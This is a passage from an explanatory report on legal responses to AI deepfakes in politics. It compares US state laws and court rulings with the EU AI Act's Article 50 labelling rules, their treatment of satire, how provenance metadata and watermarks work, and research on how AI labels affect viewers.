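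New York defines forgery as falsely making or altering a written instrument, which includes computer data, with intent to defraud, deceive or injure someone. The offence does not depend on whether the document concerns politics, whether it flatters or insults anybody, or whether AI made it. It therefore avoids most of the problems that Mendez found in AB 2839. Prosecutors must prove intent to deceive in the particular case, and nobody has to estimate how voters might react.

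The older law may suit false endorsements better than AB 2839, which was aimed mainly at fakes that made candidates look bad. A false endorsement makes a candidate look good and misrepresents the supposed endorser, who may not be running for office, as with the fake image of Taylor Swift supporting Trump.

Forgery law also leaves more room for jokes. A comedian who posts a fake endorsement of the mayor by George Washington has not really forged anything, because nobody is supposed to believe it. A realistic fake letter from a living union leader would be more dangerous, even if its author later called it satire, and a jury would have to decide what the author intended. But forgery is a poor fit for the Harris video, because a cloned voice reading a script is not obviously a written document, and the title Kohls gave it is good evidence that he did not mean to deceive.

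### Legal threats in the 2026 campaign

Candidates and satirists entered the 2026 congressional elections without a common rule on AI. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Shapanka noted that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. He warned that campaigns and AI developers faced risks from older rules written for other problems. The forgery charge is an example.

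The legal risk of sharing the same post therefore depended on the state. In Minnesota, someone who shared a realistic fake of a candidate risked prosecution. Hawaii no longer had its law against deceptive election images, but the candidate could still sue for defamation.

Mendez's order against California's AB 2839 protects only Kohls, Rickert and the Babylon Bee, and it restrains state officials and people acting with them. The law also allows private lawsuits, and the order does not directly stop a candidate or an angry viewer from suing another satirist. That satirist could cite the ruling and would probably win, but winning would take time and a lawyer. A hobbyist who received a threatening letter in October might delete the picture instead.

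Campaigns and their allies had less reason to worry. They had lawyers, and many had decided the risk was worth taking, since most of the AI ads the Wesleyan Media Project identified carried no disclaimer. One conservative group showed James Talarico, a Texas candidate, singing in a dress. He would have had difficulty winning a defamation suit, because the group could argue that no reasonable viewer took the song literally.

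### What states can still regulate

The two rulings leave states with several options, some of which Mendez suggested himself. The safest is probably a ban on false statements about when, where and how to vote. If an AI picture of an official notice gives the wrong election date, anyone can check the date, and a court does not have to guess how the picture will affect a candidate's popularity. A state could also punish lies that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters. The fake Biden call comes close to both categories, so California did not need a law as broad as AB 2839 to address its best example of harm.

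Candidates can also sue over a deepfake that damages their reputation. Public figures who sue for defamation must prove malice, which is often difficult, but someone who fakes a photograph of a bribe knows that the bribe never happened. The dispute would be over whether a reasonable viewer could take the picture as fact. The main weakness of this remedy is speed, because damages won two years later can't reverse an election loss. A state could offer faster hearings to candidates who can show real harm, but ordering the removal of political speech before a full trial would raise its own constitutional problems.

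True threats and incitement remain punishable as well, whether or not AI made the picture.

Laws against sexualised fakes are easier to defend in court than laws against political ones. On 7 May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people, by a vote of 197 to 1. Grok's maker, xAI, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. On MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), a guest said that Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California because California's law restricted political speech. The courts have not yet tested that opinion. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the judge as saying that xAI would have acted more quickly if it had truly feared irreparable harm. Like Franson, xAI failed to block the law at this stage because it had waited too long.

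Compulsory labels are the least settled option. Mendez objected to the size of California's label and to a rule that would single out jokes, which suggests that a small label on all deceptive election media might fare better in court. But he also held that any label the state forces onto non-commercial speech must survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The European Union is not bound by such a rule and has made labels central to its approach to deepfakes, with lighter requirements for satire.

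## The European Union's labelling rule and its treatment of satire

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to build machine-readable marks into what their AI systems produce, and some publishers of deepfakes to tell viewers that AI made or altered the content. It doesn't ban any political pictures. The rule for satire is lighter than the rule for other deepfakes, and much lighter than the screen-filling notice that a judge in California rejected.

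Two documents explain how to apply the article. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set out the Commission's interpretation, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), dated 10 June, covers practical matters such as label design. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing is voluntary for companies. The Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance.

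### Who marks, who labels, and from when

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning companies and other bodies that develop an AI system and offer it in the EU under their own name. A provider of an image service must mark its pictures in a form that software can read and give people a way to check for the mark. The duty covers cartoons as well as deepfakes, but not minor edits such as colour correction.

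Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, unless they do so for a personal, non-professional activity. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Viewers must be able to see or hear this disclosure without special tools, so a provider's hidden mark is not enough.

An open-source licence does not exempt an AI system from either duty. But the Commission's guidelines exclude free and open-source components, including models, that are not complete AI systems. A company that publishes only a model's weights may therefore not have to mark the model's output, but a company that builds an image service around those weights must.

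The later date of 2 December 2026 applies only to marking. It comes from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains that the law gave four extra months to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August. The guidelines make clear that the extra time does not cover labels, although the European Commission's web page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes it so loosely that a reader could think it does. Deployers have had to label new deepfakes since 2 August, but they need not label those generated earlier.

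Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate ban also began on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Such pictures would include a fake nude of a minister, but probably not the Indonesian student's picture of two presidents kissing.

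### Why satire is not exempt

Many summaries call the satire rule an exemption. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* includes clearly satirical content among the "limited exemptions". *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, an article on the draft guidelines by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, refers to an "exception" for satirical works.

The European Union's labelling rule requires deployers to disclose deepfakes even in satire, but lets them do so less obtrusively. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer's duties "are limited to disclosure of the existence of such generated or manipulated content". The disclosure must be made in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

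The same paragraph exempts uses that the law authorises in order to detect or prosecute crime, to which the duty to disclose "shall not apply". Legislators did not use those words for satire, and under the guidelines satirical deepfakes remain subject to the duty.

Much AI satire needs no label because the duty to disclose covers only deepfakes, and an obvious cartoon is not a deepfake. The summaries are right that much of it is exempt, but they give a different reason.

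### Does someone posting a meme count as a deployer?

Private individuals usually do not have to label the AI-generated memes they post. The guidelines' examples of personal use outside the Act include an individual who makes deepfakes "in their personal capacity" and spreads them on social media. A pensioner who posts a cartoon of the finance minister asleep on a pile of money therefore does not have to label it, and the same would be true of a realistic fake photograph of the scene, even if thousands of people believed it.

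The exclusion ends when the activity becomes professional. The Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, along with other business or freelance work. A satirist who lives on subscriptions is therefore a deployer. If a volunteer makes a picture on behalf of a political party, the party's duty to label covers it. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to an unpaid campaigner with a million followers, because the use must be "purely personal" as well as non-professional, and the guidelines do not discuss such a person.

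People and platforms that only pass on someone else's picture are not deployers either. The Commission encourages platforms to keep existing labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. Publishers outside the EU are covered if they expect people in the EU to see their deepfakes, for example because they post them on the open internet. It would be very hard, though, to collect a fine from a studio in Tehran.

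The exclusion means ordinary people do not have to study the law before they make a joke. It also leaves a large gap, since many of the misleading pictures that spread during elections come from private accounts. The service that made the pensioner's picture must still mark it, but other users will not see that mark as they scroll.

### When is satire "evident"?

A professional first has to decide whether the picture is a deepfake. The Act's definition covers AI content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and that someone could mistake for genuine or true. The Commission's guidelines extend "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but believable person counts. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, nor does a cartoon version of a picture of a historical event.

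The maker's intention is irrelevant at this stage. The deployer also has to consider more than the average viewer, because a picture may count as a deepfake if it would fool children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI who are likely to see it. California's law applied a reasonable-person standard, which is more generous to satirists.

The cartoon of the minister passes easily, since nobody would take a drawing for a record of a real event. The fake photograph, with a believable office and a harsh flash, is a deepfake. Whether it qualifies for the lighter rule depends on whether viewers can tell that it is satire, which the Commission defines as work meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. The guidelines list three things to consider:

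1. The style of the work, such as irony or exaggeration.
2. The place where it appears, and whether people associate that place with satire.
3. What the audience expects.

The ordinary rule applies if the picture's nature might be unclear to its audience, or if the picture is partly satirical and partly informative.

An image can meet both tests, although one requires that it could fool someone and the other that its satire be obvious, because people can recognise a joke and still believe that the photograph is real. Satirical magazines often print real photographs with mocking captions. A reader who saw the sleeping minister in such a magazine would know that it was making fun of him but, without a label, might still think he had really dozed off in his office.

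The same file needs the ordinary label if a rival party's press office posts it with the caption "Leaked tonight", because nothing in the caption or the setting suggests humour and the post looks like news. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have the same problem if a European government had published it, because even a defender of the picture conceded that some viewers might miss the joke.

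### Where may the label go?

Under the Commission's code, every visual label must include the letters "AI" in capitals. The Commission provides free icons, including one that adds the word "generated" and one that adds "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, the icons with an added word were significantly clearer and more noticeable.

For an ordinary deepfake, the label goes on the picture itself, for example in the top right corner, or in an overlay that looks as if it is on the picture. Viewers must notice it at once, without clicking. For evident satire, the label may go outside the frame, next to the picture, as long as people can see it without doing anything. A gallery may put the notice on a leaflet or an entrance ticket. A notice buried in a website's terms of use would not be enough for either.

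| Who posts the picture | Cartoon of the minister | Realistic fake photograph of the minister |
|---|---|---|
| A private person | No label | No label |
| A satirical magazine, among its other jokes | No label | Label, which may go beside the picture |
| A party's press office, as a supposed leak | No label | Label on the picture |

The EU's approach avoids much of what was wrong with California's notice. The code sets no minimum size for the label, as long as people can read it. The label says only that AI made or changed the picture, whereas California's had to say that the work was satire or parody. A small "AI" beside the photograph of the minister shows viewers that AI was used without explaining the joke.

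A label beside a picture is easy to lose, however. If a reader saves the magazine's photograph and posts it elsewhere, the label stays on the magazine's page. The picture then reaches people who need the label most because they don't know the picture came from a satirical magazine. Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris lost its title in this way when Elon Musk reposted it. A label on the picture itself is safer, but cropping can remove it, as probably happened to the first maker's watermarks on the Rafah image.

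### How hidden marks work

The code generally requires two kinds of hidden mark, because neither is reliable enough alone. The first is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. It records that AI made or altered the content. The provider adds a digital signature, which works roughly as follows:

1. Software calculates a short code from the picture and its record.
2. The provider signs that code with a secret key.
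3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but it cannot show whether the scene is true. It is also easy to lose, because it is stored in the file's metadata and a screenshot copies only what is on the screen.

The second mark is a watermark hidden in the pixels. In a simple version, software follows a secret pattern to make some pixels one step brighter and others one step darker, a change people can't see. A detector adds up the brightness of the pixels that should be brighter, subtracts the brightness of those that should be darker, and divides by the total number of pixels. The result is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the two groups nearly cancel out.

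This kind of watermark can survive a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels. Compression changes many pixels slightly, but the pattern is spread over perhaps a million of them, so the small errors average out. Cropping, rotating and resizing cause more trouble because they shift the pixels out of line with the pattern, and the detector has to realign them. Commercial watermarks are more elaborate, but determined editing can still defeat them.

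| Signal | After a screenshot | After someone saves and reposts the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Lost | Often lost, because platforms remove it |
| Hidden watermark | Should survive | Should survive ordinary compression and resizing |
| Label on the picture | Survives unless cropped | Survives unless cropped |
| Label beside the picture | Survives only if it is in the shot | Lost |

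Under the code, providers should test their marks against screenshots, cropping, compression, printing and scanning, but the marks only have to withstand these as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so for now someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' detectors. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat still learns nothing from the mark, which is true unless the chat app reads the mark and shows a label.

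Platforms label AI-generated content inconsistently. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content with standard AI marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61 per cent of the uploads. The audit also looked at deepfakes that experts had identified on the platforms, in areas of serious risk to society, and only 33 per cent of those had a platform's label.

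When the marks are gone, the remaining option is software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself. LeeYouk tested one such detector on 400 images. It caught 73 per cent of the fully generated pictures but only 35 per cent of the real photographs that AI had partly edited, and it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the authentic images. An edited photograph like the one of Levy Armstrong is therefore harder to catch than a fully generated picture. The experts who wrote the code concluded that this method was not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

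### What do labels do to viewers?

LeeYouk's main study, from November 2026, tested a more detailed alternative to a plain "AI" label. In an experimental social media feed, creators could credit AI for particular parts of a picture, explain why they had used it, and attach the original photograph. Viewers could open this record, see how often the creator had disclosed AI use before, and blur the AI-made areas.

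Fifteen creators and 15 viewers in the United States took part. Each creator uploaded three pictures about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Each viewer examined three posts with fully generated images, three with partly edited images and three with unaltered photographs. Viewers then rated one example of each kind from 1 to 5.

| Example | Average credibility | Average likelihood of sharing |
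|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Partly edited with AI | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| No AI | 4.27 | 3.40 |

The labels may have caused some of this difference, but the study cannot show how much. The three examples depicted different things, and no comparison group saw the same pictures without labels. Viewers may simply have found the real photograph more believable.

The study gives better evidence that people judge a post's honesty separately from its accuracy. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with how a post disclosed its use of AI but did not trust the picture. One viewer said that AI-generated content was inherently less trustworthy, "even if it's proactively disclosed by the publisher". This is a good result for satirists, because readers can approve of the magazine's openness without believing that the minister slept on a pile of money.

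Detailed credits also introduced new errors. Creators given the same picture and instructions described the AI's role differently, and one chose "audio cleanup" for all three still images. Nine of the 15 creators attached a source image to a picture that came with no original. Eight said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI. The EU's plain icon requires much less work and leaves fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

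In earlier experiments that LeeYouk summarises, Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. The warnings did more to discourage sharing. Article 50 requires the kind of label that mentions only AI, so it may make people more sceptical of a fake photograph without doing much to stop its spread.

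Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them, as intended. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true. In the EU, private users do not have to label their deepfakes, so people who get used to seeing labels on professional work may wrongly assume that an unlabelled picture is real.

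These findings don't show how often viewers mistake AI satire for fact. LeeYouk's participants saw war pictures in a news setting, and the earlier experiments mostly concerned news and misleading posts. Individual cases, such as Eliot Higgins's AI pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, show only that the mistake happens. To measure the effect of the EU's rule, researchers would need to show similar groups of people the same satirical deepfake with a label on it, a label beside it or no label, and then ask what they believed had happened.

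### Stigma, evasion and the case for labels

One objection is that labels stigmatise lawful work. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In an earlier stage of the feed study, a creator who used AI to extend magazine pictures had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. An illustrator who depends on a reputation for skill could lose work this way. The harm is probably smaller for a satirical magazine, whose readers do not expect its pictures to be evidence.

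The Commission argues that people need to know where content comes from to make informed decisions. It hopes that labels will reduce deception, fraud and manipulation and protect trust in public debate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read.

The right to know is a more convincing argument than the claim about trust, since it holds even if a label changes nobody's opinion. The claim about trust is weaker because the experiments suggest that labels can reduce trust in honest creators and in true claims. According to the code, a label is meant to tell people about a picture's artificial origin, not whether they should trust it, but viewers do not always make that distinction.

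The other common objection is that deceivers will ignore the rule. Someone who posts a fake photograph as a leak will not add an icon that exposes it, and an anonymous poster is hard to fine. The visible label therefore mostly affects people who were willing to be honest. The provider's mark is more useful against deceivers because it doesn't depend on the poster's cooperation. If a party's press office makes a fake leak with a hosted service and posts a screenshot, a journalist may still find the watermark. A more careful deceiver can avoid the watermark by using an altered open-weight model.

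Professional publishers who don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a satirical magazine with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000. That could still frighten a small publisher, especially as nobody can be certain which jokes an authority will consider evidently satirical. But a publisher who is unsure can still publish the joke with the ordinary label in the corner of the picture.
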